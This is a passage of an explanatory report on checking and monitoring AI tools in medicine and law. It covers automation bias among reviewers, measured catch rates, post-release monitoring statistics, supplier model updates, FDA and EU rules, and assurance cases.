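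People tend to defer more when an output is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. But some reviewers skip even easy checks, such as looking up whether a cited legal case exists. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited numerous cases that AI had invented.

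Careful review takes a lot of time. At five minutes each, checking 10,000 discharge summaries takes 833 hours. If the tool failed on 2% of summaries and doctors caught 60% of the failures, they would correct one failure for about every seven hours of work. If the tool failed a tenth as often and doctors still caught 60% of the failures, they would work about 70 hours for each correction. Many would probably start to read less carefully. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors.

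### Where review worked

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with the help of a model that interprets images. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. By a strict definition of harm, adopting a wrong prediction harmed the pathologist's judgement in only 12 observations. Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they could also have been wrong without the model's influence. Harm was probably rare partly because the pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, whereas CORA's users saw only passages that the system had chosen.

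A trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found no sign that doctors were copying an AI. A classifier could hardly tell whether a doctor's notes came from a consultation with or without the chatbot's help, which the researchers took as evidence against automation bias. But the comparison doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, and similar notes could also mean that they largely ignored it.

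Warnings about particular answers may help reviewers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating. Three LLMs from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, if all three LLMs share an error, a green light could make it more convincing.

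A popular suggestion is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. CORA's users did this, and often still gave up correct answers. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a custom version of GPT-4 and 70 clinicians. The clinicians scored 85% when the model answered first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only conventional resources, they scored 75%. For the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians did 8.9 points better when the model answered first.

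The order also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the model did. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the model's answer before showing it the doctor's. The trial included no deliberate errors, so it doesn't show whether giving their own diagnosis first helps doctors to reject bad advice.

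Giving doctors more time might also help, but none of these trials varied it. *AI Consilium* mentions an earlier trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but also took longer, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra thought.

### Trust built on a few answers

People also decide which tasks to give a model and which answers to check closely, often after seeing only a few of its answers. To study how they do this, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants to estimate how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then to revise that estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. They collected 18,972 such judgements, trained a small language model to predict the revisions, and compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight LLMs.

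A more capable model can lead to more errors in use if people misjudge where it is reliable. Suppose model A answers questions about adult doses correctly and fails at everything else. Model B also explains rare drug interactions correctly, but gets children's doses wrong. A pharmacist learns to use A only for adult doses, where it makes no errors. After seeing B explain an obscure interaction, she assumes it can also handle children's doses, and uses it equally for all three tasks. A third of the answers she gets are now wrong, even though B is at least as good as A on every question.

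Vafa and colleagues found signs of this effect when errors had serious consequences. For users who would rely on a model if they were at least 50% sure of its answer, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For users who required 99% confidence, it scored lowest, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. At that threshold, the score mostly measures how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong.

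These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, the gap at the 99% threshold was small, and participants judged unnamed, hypothetical LLMs from single answers. People have since had years to learn where LLMs fail. But the mismatch remains, since *Humanity's First Exam* showed that the leading models of 2026 still get some questions wrong that most people find easy.

### What to measure before relying on review

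A hospital should measure what share of its tool's failures its own doctors catch under their normal workload. The most direct way is to have doctors edit and sign summaries as usual, then have independent experts compare both the draft and the signed version with the patient's record before each summary goes out. This shows which failures the doctors corrected, which they missed, and which errors they introduced.

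Such a test needs many draft summaries because failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, about 20 of 1,000 drafts would contain a failure. If the doctors caught 12 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 36% to 81%. Even if the tool's failure rate were known to be exactly 2%, the rate after review could be from 0.4% to 1.3%. Estimating a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points would take about 92 failures, or 4,600 drafts.

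The hospital should report the catch rate separately for severe failures and for omissions, because doctors who correct every wrong ward name but overlook most missing blood thinners could still have a good overall rate. The hospital should also record how long doctors spend on each summary and whether they open the sources, particularly on busy days. Comparing the signed summaries with ones doctors write unaided would show whether the tool and its reviewers together do better than doctors alone.

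A measured catch rate applies only to similar reviewers using the same tool. A hospital can't assume that patients would catch the errors doctors catch, as participants in Bean and colleagues' study were hardly better than chance at picking out a model's correct suggestions. The hospital also has to measure the rate again after an update, because a new model may make errors that are rarer but more plausible. It can review a sample of summaries after release to see whether the rate holds. Until it has these measurements, it should not claim a lower failure rate on the grounds that a doctor signs every summary.

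## Monitoring after release

A failure rate measured before release may not hold even in the first week of ordinary use. One reason, given in the BMJ Group article *Regulating AI in healthcare*, is that a trial's protocol may fix staffing levels and record-keeping, which vary in a busy hospital. Monitoring means measuring failures during use, and restricting or withdrawing the system if there are too many. The main drawback is that many of these failures have already reached patients by the time they are counted.

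### A monitoring system step by step

Suppose a group of hospitals has released the medicines assistant, and patients ask it 10,000 questions a week. A monitoring system for it might work like this:

1. The software logs every use. It stores the question, the answer, the passages it retrieved, any decision by a filter, the time, and the versions of the model, its instructions and the drug-label database. Without the version numbers, nobody could later tell whether failures began with an update.
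2. Pharmacists review a sample. Each week they judge 100 answers chosen at random, which takes about eight hours at five minutes each.
3. The software tracks proxy signals, which are measurements that tend to change when failures do. Examples are how often the assistant declines to answer, how often patients rephrase a question or ask for a pharmacist, and how often two runs disagree.
4. Alarms follow rules that the hospitals wrote before release. If the assistant approves a dose that could kill someone, staff investigate the same day. For slower changes, a statistical test on the reviewed cases decides when to raise the alarm.
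5. Named people act on the alarm. The pharmacist on duty can switch the assistant off without waiting for a committee or for the supplier, which would lose money if the hospitals stopped using it.

Proxy signals cover every use and can change within hours, but they're ambiguous. More requests for a pharmacist could mean the answers have worsened, or that a new page layout has made the request button easier to find. A change in a signal is therefore a good reason to review more cases, but not enough to conclude that the assistant is failing more often.

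If the hospitals switched the assistant off, they would need about 21 full-time pharmacists to answer 10,000 questions a week. They are therefore more likely to act promptly if they have prepared smaller steps, such as returning to the previous version or sending all questions about children to a pharmacist.

### How long an alarm takes

Suppose an update doubles the assistant's failure rate from 1% to 2%. The pharmacists then find two failures a week on average instead of one. They can learn little from a single week, because even at 1% they would find two or more failures in about a quarter of weeks.

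A sequential test adds up the evidence from week to week. It keeps a score, which starts at 0 on the day of the update:

- Each failure adds ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01) = 0.693, because a failure is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%.
- Each correct answer adds ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99), which is about −0.0102.
- The alarm goes off when the score reaches ln 100 = 4.61. The results so far are then at least 100 times as likely at 2% as at 1%.

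If the failure rate is still 1%, the chance that the score ever reaches the threshold is at most 1%. If the rate is 2%, the score's average gain per case is:

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 ≈ 0.0039

Reaching 4.61 therefore takes about 1,180 cases on average, or 12 weeks at 100 a week. In that time the assistant produces about 1,200 more failures than it would have at the old rate. The standard deviation is nearly nine weeks, so the hospitals could easily wait five months.

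By the time of the alarm, the pharmacists have typically found about 24 failures where they would have expected 12. They review one answer in 100, so each extra failure they find represents about 100 extra failures in use. The harm before an alarm thus depends heavily on the share of uses that experts review. The table shows this for 10,000 uses a week, with the test set for the rise in each row:

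| Failure rate | Reviews per week | Cases before the alarm | Delay | Extra failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 2% | 100 | 1,180 | 12 weeks | 1,200 |
| 1% to 2% | 500 | 1,180 | 17 days | 240 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 100 | 11,900 | 2.3 years | 1,200 |
| 1% to 5% | 100 | 110 | 8 days | 450 |

A system that fails less often is harder to monitor, because a rise in its failure rate takes longer to detect. If the rate were 0.1%, the pharmacists would need more than two years to notice that it had doubled.

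The test needs a small change if nobody knows when the failure rate might start to rise. After a year at 1%, the score would have fallen to about −16, and a doubling of the rate would then take another year to trigger the alarm. The usual solution, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), is to reset the score to 0 whenever it falls below 0. This would detect the doubling in about ten weeks on average, but it would also raise a false alarm about once every seven years.

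### Choosing which cases to review

The pharmacists can detect a rise in failures much sooner if they concentrate on suspicious cases. Suppose the proxy signals flag 500 of the 10,000 weekly questions, including 60 of the 100 that fail. If failures double everywhere, the failure rate among flagged questions rises from 12% to 24%, and a test needs about 84 flagged questions to detect the change. If the pharmacists use all 100 weekly reviews on flagged questions, they would detect the rise after about six days and 84 extra failures, instead of 12 weeks and 1,200.

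But the pharmacists would then never see an unflagged question. If an update caused a new kind of failure that no signal detected, they could review flagged questions for years without finding it.

Splitting the reviews avoids most of this problem. With 50 flagged and 50 unflagged questions a week, the pharmacists would detect the general doubling in about 12 days. If the 100 extra failures a week were all among the unflagged questions, detection would take about 12 weeks, no longer than with 100 random reviews. Fifty unflagged questions are enough because failures among them were rare before, which makes an increase easier to detect. The hospitals have to weight the two halves when they estimate the overall failure rate.

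### Failures nobody reports

Patient complaints cost almost nothing to collect and can reveal a rise in the failure rate. If patients report one failure in 50, a failure rate of 1% produces two reports a week, and a rate of 2% produces four. A sequential test on the number of reports would detect this doubling in about six weeks, half the time the pharmacists' random sample takes.

This works only if patients keep reporting the same share of failures. After a news story about chatbots and overdoses, reports might double even though the assistant hasn't changed. More seriously, patients can report only the failures they notice. Suppose the assistant starts approving full doses for people with liver disease. A patient who trusts the answer has no reason to complain. If she becomes ill two weeks later, the doctor who treats her may not know that she asked the assistant. The number of reports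 stays at two a week while the failure rate rises.

Patients will probably miss many failures, given how badly Bean and colleagues' participants judged the models' suggestions. Random expert review can find these failures because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. But the pharmacists see only the conversation, not what happened afterwards. The hospitals could check whether patients who asked about paracetamol were later admitted with liver damage, though this takes longer and requires access to patients' records.

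### Users, world, model or adjudicator

A measured failure rate can rise for several reasons, and each needs a different response. One is drift, a gradual change in a system's performance. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA attributes drift to changing patient populations, data environments or model components. Another is a change in adjudicators, which alters the measured rate even if the system performs as well as before.

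| What changed | Example | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | A children's clinic starts to use the assistant | Compare the mix of questions with last year's |
| World | A manufacturer changes the maximum dose on a label | Compare the failures with the old and new labels |
| Model | The supplier replaces the model | Put a fixed set of questions to the system again |
| Adjudicator | Pharmacists become stricter after an accident | Have them judge old answers again |

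A change in users can double the failure rate without any change to the model. Suppose the assistant fails on 0.5% of questions about adults and 5% of those about children. If children's questions increase from a ninth of the total to a third, the overall rate rises from 1% to 2%. The hospitals can check for this by applying last year's failure rate for each group to this year's mix of questions. If the result is close to 2%, the new mix explains the rise, and they should improve the assistant's answers about children or send those questions to a pharmacist, since returning to the previous model wouldn't help.

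To check the adjudicators, the hospitals can mix saved answers into the weekly pile without saying which they are. If the pharmacists once marked 50 of 100 saved answers as failures and now mark 65, their standard has changed. The same check works for an LLM judge, which its supplier may update.

Monitoring can miss a change in the world if the adjudicators don't know about it. When a court overrules a judgment, a legal research tool's answers that still rely on it become wrong. A lawyer who hasn't heard about the ruling will mark those answers as correct, and so will a program that compares them with last year's answer key. The measured failure rate then stays flat while the true rate rises. Somebody therefore has to track new rulings, guidelines and drug labels and update the answer key.

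### When the supplier changes the model

Many products depend on a model that another company runs and updates. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA treats updates by outside model developers as a source of change separate from the device maker's own updates. Under the controls the agency is considering, makers might only have to document some changes but need the FDA's permission before making others. The FDA also asks how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways.

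The simplest control is version pinning, in which the customer's software requests a dated version of the model instead of the latest one. The supplier can then release a new version without changing the customer's product. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes. However, suppliers eventually retire old versions, so pinning mostly gives the customer time to test the replacement. Pinning also doesn't freeze the rest of the product, such as the retrieval database.

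Repeat benchmarking can detect unannounced changes to a model. The hospitals regularly run a fixed set of questions and compare the results with earlier ones. Innolitics has argued since 2024 for doing this every night, in case a cloud supplier has changed the model. The comparison is fairly sensitive because the questions stay the same. Suppose the old version failed on 10 of 1,000 questions and the new one fails on 20, with 5 answers newly right and 15 newly wrong. If the two versions were equally good, 15 or more of the 20 changed answers would be newly wrong only about 2% of the time.

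That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but a team that ran the comparison every night would see such a result by chance about once every seven weeks. The team should repeat the benchmark before acting, and read the 15 newly wrong answers. If most of them concern the same drug, chance is an unlikely explanation. The benchmark can detect in one night a change that expert review might take 12 weeks to find, but only if the change affects questions in the fixed set. It can't detect a change in what patients ask.

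Makers can also agree with the regulator in advance on how to handle updates. In the US, a predetermined change control plan describes the changes a maker expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. For the medicines assistant, a plan might permit a new model version if it fails no more often than the old one, both on the whole benchmark and on each group of patients. Innolitics compares this to programmers writing tests before code, except that here the FDA approves the tests.

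Such a plan can't help with an update that the device maker never hears about. The FDA has therefore raised the idea of a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would confidentially give the agency information about its model, including commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information, which is a serious weakness in a voluntary scheme. A hospital or device maker with a large contract may get better results by demanding that the developer notify it of updates directly.

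### Releasing in stages

AI systems can be released in stages. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) recommends an "L-plate" approach to authorising new AI models, named after the red L that learner drivers in Britain have to display. A new system would start under restrictions, which the regulator would relax as evidence accumulated.

Utah began a pilot on 5 October 2026 that works in this way. As Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), an AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Doctors' oversight loosens in stages, and the zero-failure rule shows how much each stage could establish:

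| Patients | What the doctor does | 95% upper confidence bound if there are no failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% after 100 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% after 500 |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These bounds would be acceptable for some failures and far too high for others. Prescribing a slightly unsuitable acne cream to one patient in 170 might be tolerable, but the same error rate would be very bad for a system that prescribed blood thinners. If one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous reaction, a sample of 500 patients has only a 39% chance of including at least one such case. The pilot is much easier to defend because it involves only a few drugs, all relatively safe.

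The bounds also depend on the doctor recognising every failure and on later patients resembling the first 500. A doctor who sees only what the patient submitted can't correct for a fact the patient left out. Early users may be younger or more comfortable with technology than later ones. Once the doctor checks only a weekly sample, the same delays apply as for the medicines assistant.

Releasing to few people at first greatly reduces the harm from a bad system. Suppose the medicines assistant starts with 100 questions a week and pharmacists review every answer afterwards. If its failure rate is 2% instead of 1%, the pharmacists still need about 12 weeks to find out, but only about 12 extra failures occur in that time, compared with 1,200 if the hospitals had released it to everyone.

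### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act will require monitoring of every high-risk system, but its duties for these systems don't yet apply in practice. Article 72 requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how a system performs for as long as it is in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to monitor it, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Under Article 73, providers must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if it may have caused a death. The Act leaves most incident reports about medical devices to the existing rules for those devices.

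Article 72 is potentially the most useful of these duties, because a deadline for reporting incidents only helps if someone notices them. But the Act sets no minimum number of cases for experts to review. A provider that reviewed 100 cases a week and one that reviewed 500 could both say they monitor systematically, although the first would take five times as long to notice a rise in failures.

In *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, Yesil (2026) reports that the US FDA has hired ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, to build a national system for tracking how AI performs in hospitals. ECRI will analyse about 12 months of data from a group of hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so the results will not be available soon.

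A shared monitoring system could detect problems that one hospital would miss. If 20 hospitals use the same product and each reviews 100 cases a week, together they could detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2% in about four days. They would have to define failures the same way and record which version of the product each hospital used. The results may also depend on which hospitals join, since those that volunteer may already monitor their systems unusually well.

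### Evidence before or after release

The most disputed monitoring question in the FDA's discussion paper is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy to device makers, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release measures one version of a model on one group of patients, often months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody could have predicted. It adds that the cost of such studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a financial interest in the answer, but it is right that a study before release covers only one version of the model.

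The American Hospital Association argued more cautiously in response to an earlier FDA request in 2025. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it suggested that detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, could speed up clearance of new devices without making them less safe.

Lenz doubts that much will change. She notes that FDA guidance already says data collected after release can sometimes settle remaining questions about whether a device works, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring it describes. Without them, it could accept weaker evidence before release and then be unable to require the monitoring meant to compensate for it.

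Commenters also disagree about who should monitor these devices. Healthcare providers told the FDA in autumn 2026 that developers should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers know most about the model, but hospitals hold the patient records that show what happened after it was used, so neither can monitor well alone. CTA, which represents technology companies, acknowledges that there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor the devices and how.

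MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA asked about monitoring in 2025, patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules rather than add new duties. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups similarly thought the quality-control rules that makers already follow were sufficient. A company can reasonably hold this view if it also accepts the current demands for evidence before release. But if the FDA relaxed those demands without adding monitoring duties, there would be less evidence overall.

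In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, takes a middle position on strictness, asking for testing and monitoring requirements that increase gradually with risk. It warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories would encourage makers to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also asks the FDA not to assume that a tool is riskier just because patients use it. That may be fair for a tool that prepares someone for an appointment, but it's less convincing for the medicines assistant, because no professional checks its answer before the patient takes a dose.

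The FDA's small-scale TEMPO pilot already exempts companies from the requirement for authorisation before release while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

Whether monitoring justifies accepting uncertainty at release depends on what the uncertainty is about. To tell whether the medicines assistant fails on 1% or 2% of ordinary questions, experts need to review about 1,180 cases, whether before or after release. They could do this during shadow deployment, when no patient sees the answers. Waiting until after a full release saves no expert time and could cause about 1,200 extra failures. Monitoring is a much better reason to accept uncertainty about harms too rare for any affordable trial to detect, or about changes that haven't happened yet. Even then, the FDA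 would need to keep the first release small and be able to stop it quickly.

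## Which evidence to collect first and how to combine it

A hospital can't settle every doubt about a system before release, so it has to decide which to settle first. The best order depends on what the hospital wants to claim, because a test is useful only if its result could change what it does.

### A procedure for ranking the evidence

1. State the claim. Nobody can test "the assistant is safe". The hospital could test this instead: when adults ask the medicines assistant in English about paracetamol or ibuprofen, version 3.2 approves a dose above the label's limit in at most one answer in 1,000. This names the users, the task, the version, the failure and the acceptable rate. Milder failures, such as refusing a permitted dose, need a separate and higher limit, which patients should help to set.
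2. List the assumptions. For each planned piece of evidence, write down how the result could be good and the claim still false.
3. Estimate four things for each assumption: how much harm would follow if it were false, how likely it is to be false, what a test would cost, and whether anyone would notice the failures in use soon enough to reverse the harm.
4. Start with the assumptions whose failure would cause severe harm that nobody would notice or could reverse. Among those, prefer the most doubtful and the cheapest to test.
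5. Run the first test and rank the rest again, since the result may change the system, the claim or the other estimates.

With invented estimates, the ranking for the medicines assistant might look like this:

| Assumption | Harm if false | Chance it is false | Expert time to test | Noticed and reversible in use? | When to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacists recognise a wrong approval | Severe | 10% | 10 hours | No | First |
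| The assistant asks about liver disease before it permits a dose | Severe | 40% | 20 hours | No | Second |
| The test questions resemble those that patients ask in winter | Severe | 30% | 250 hours | Rarely | Third |
| The assistant rarely refuses permitted doses | Mild | 30% | 30 hours | Yes | After release |
| Answers arrive within ten seconds at busy times | Mild | 30% | 40 hours | Yes | After release |

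The first assumption to test is that the pharmacists judge answers accurately. It is the least doubtful assumption, but the other tests rely on the same pharmacists' judgments. The hospital can test it by planting known errors among the answers they review.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose that developers of the most advanced AI models rank doubts in a similar way, by their effect on the overall argument, the probability that they are justified, and the effort needed to resolve them. If the argument fails, testing the most damaging doubt early can save a lot of work and, when the system is already in use, shorten the time that people are exposed to it. However, the method assumes that the doubts are independent of each other, and the example of the pharmacists shows that this is not always true.

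### What can wait for monitoring

Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions a week and has two faults, each affecting one answer in 1,000. One fault cuts answers off in mid-sentence. Patients complain within a day, and staff return to the previous version after one or two people have had to ask again. The other fault approves full doses for people with liver disease. If the hospital discovers this fault only after six months, about 260 people will have received the wrong advice. Switching the assistant off then prevents further harm but doesn't reverse any liver damage already done.

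The hospital can therefore leave the first fault partly to monitoring, but it needs evidence about the second before release. It also needs evidence before release about any severe and irreversible failure, even an obvious one, because monitoring can't detect the failure until it has harmed someone. Visible, reversible failures are still worth a quick test, because a fault that cut off every answer would affect about 1,400 patients in a day.

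The same distinction applies in law. A lawyer who finds an invented case before filing a brief can delete it, but a client whose lawyer relied on the wrong deadline may lose the right to sue.

### The value of a test

Even a good test can cost more than it is worth. The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the hospital knows the test's result beforehand. To calculate this, the hospital has to express gains, losses and costs in the same unit.

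Suppose deploying the assistant gains 100 if it is sound and loses 300 if it isn't, and there is a 20% chance that it is unsound. Not deploying is worth 0. Deploying now is worth, on average:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

A study would catch 80% of unsound systems and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. If the hospital deploys only after a pass, the decision is worth:

0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 300 = 60

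The study therefore adds 40. A simpler check catches only 30% of unsound systems and rejects 5% of sound ones, which gives:

0.8 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.7 × 300 = 34

The check adds 14 and the study adds 40. If the check costs 2 and the study costs 30, the check is worth 12 after costs and the study 10, so the check comes first even though it is weaker evidence. If the assistant passes the check, the study would add about 29 more, slightly less than its cost. A perfect test could add at most 60, so the hospital should never pay more than that for any test.

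A larger loss changes the ranking. The table shows what each plan is worth after costs, with the hospital deploying only if the results justify it:

| Loss if unsound | Deploy now | Check only | Study only | Check, then study if it passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 20 | 32 | 30 | 31 |
| 400 | 0 | 18 | 26 | 28 |
| 1,000 | −120 | −2 | 2 | 11 |
| 1,500 | −220 | −2 | −18 | −3 |

Above a loss of 320, the study alone is worth more than the check alone. At 1,000, passing the check would no longer justify deployment, so running the check by itself is a waste of money. Running it before the study is still useful because it rules out some bad systems cheaply. At 1,500, every plan is worse than doing nothing, so the hospital should neither test nor deploy this version.

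The last column assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the check catches only unsound systems that the study would also catch, then at a loss of 1,000 the combination is worth −1 instead of 11. The hospital would then do better with the study alone.

These sums also add up gains and losses across different people, so saving thousands of patients ten minutes each could appear to outweigh a few deaths. To prevent this, the hospital should set its limit on severe failures before it calculates anything.

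### The FDA's risk grid

Few organisations will do this calculation for every system, and a regulator needs a rule that works before anyone has estimated the probabilities. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices describes a possible grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the device acts, for which Lenz lists four levels: giving information without directing action, directing action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

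The FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show that giving information alone can be high-risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

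The medicines assistant directs action when it tells a patient that she can take another 1,000 mg. According to Hall Render, the FDA notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such an answer less directive. An answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal. A conversation could start with what paracetamol is and end with how many tablets to take tonight, so the hospital has to rank the assistant by the most directive answer a conversation can realistically reach. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to judge an answer.

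Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, in which risk combines the probability and severity of harm. The comparison is approximate because the grid uses a system's independence in place of probability, and an autonomous system that fails once in a million uses may cause less harm than an adviser that fails once in 50. Independence is a reasonable substitute only until the failure rate has been measured, but the hospital has to decide how much testing to do before then.

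The grid is also unfinished. Covington points out that it isn't clear how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for medical devices. Hall Render lists clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside the FDA's authority over devices, so the discharge tool might not appear on the grid, even though leaving a blood thinner out of its output could kill a patient.

### How US banks rank their models

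Banks have had guidance on ranking models by risk since 2011. In April 2026, US regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies. It uses three main factors:

- Inherent risk, which rises with a model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs, and also depends on the quality of its data.
- Exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on the output, for example the size of the loan portfolio.
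- Purpose, such as meeting a legal requirement or managing financial risk.

Exposure and purpose together determine how material a model is. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to record that it exists and watch for changes that would make it material. A highly material model needs much more rigorous oversight. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need prevents this, they should tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and consider controls, such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

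Exposure is a useful addition to the FDA's two axes. If one answer in 10,000 causes serious harm, a clinic that receives 10,000 questions a year can expect one such case, while a national service that receives ten million can expect 1,000. The bank guidance also covers aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on the same data or assumptions. A hospital has this problem if its medicines assistant, discharge tool and triage system all use the same LLM. The FDA's grid deals more directly than the bank guidance with how much a system can do without a person's approval.

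Neither scheme specifies how many cases to test, and neither is currently a binding standard for LLMs. The FDA's paper is only for discussion. The bank guidance excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. The consultancy CRA reports in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the agencies plan to request information about generative and agentic AI.

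### Assurance cases

Once a hospital has collected its evidence, it has to show how that evidence supports the claim. It can do this with an assurance case, a written argument that also states the assumptions. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a widely discussed method for writing assurance cases. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), such a case contains claims, evidence, arguments that connect them, and defeaters, which are reasons to doubt any of these parts.

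For the medicines assistant, the main claim might depend on four smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The failure rate on the test population is at most one in 1,000 | 3,000 independent answers without a failure | Several questions came from the same patient |
| The test questions resemble current ones | Comparison with last week's questions | The sample contains no questions about cold remedies |
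| The pharmacists recognise wrong approvals | Test with planted errors | The planted errors were unusually obvious |
| The tested version is the one in use | Supplier's version records | The supplier changed a filter without notice |

The hospital then investigates each defeater. If the sample lacks questions about cold remedies, the hospital can test the assistant on more of them, or exclude cold remedies from the claim and make the assistant refuse questions about them. Under Assurance 2.0, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, a claim counts as unsupported until someone has refuted each defeater or explicitly accepted it as a remaining doubt. Every claim that depends on an unsupported claim is also unsupported, so one unresolved defeater about cold remedies leaves the main claim unsupported.

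The structure makes it harder to overlook a weak assumption when a test result is good. Suppose the main claim depends on all four claims, and the assessors are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, their confidence in the main claim is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If they don't know how the doubts are related, they can add the four 5% doubts together, which puts their confidence at 80% or more.

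Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for a small part of an argument about cyberattacks. To be 95% sure of its conclusion, they would have needed to be about 99.3% sure of each of seven components, which they think would be very hard to achieve. Adding a necessary step that the writer had left unstated always lowers the calculated confidence, so a careful case can look weaker than one that leaves such steps out.

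### Conservative Bayesian inference

Test results are easier to combine with earlier evidence than a whole argument is. Bayes' theorem takes a prior, the set of beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it according to how well each possible rate predicts the results. But experts can rarely justify a probability for every possible rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference as a response. The experts state only the beliefs they can support, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

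Suppose the hospital concludes from records of the previous version that there is an 80% chance the assistant fails at most once in 10,000 answers. It has no justified view about the other 20%. It wants to claim a failure rate of at most one in 1,000.

The most pessimistic prior puts the 80% at exactly one in 10,000. It puts the other 20% just above one in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean test result is as likely as possible. After n independent answers without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least:

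0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

The hospital is 91% sure after 1,000 answers without a failure and 98% sure after 3,000. It reaches 95% after about 1,730. The zero-failure rule needs 3,000 answers for a 95% upper confidence bound, but the two 95% figures mean different things, because the Bayesian one is a probability that depends on the hospital's earlier beliefs. If the hospital had been only 50% sure at the start, it would have needed about 3,270 answers without a failure to reach 95%.

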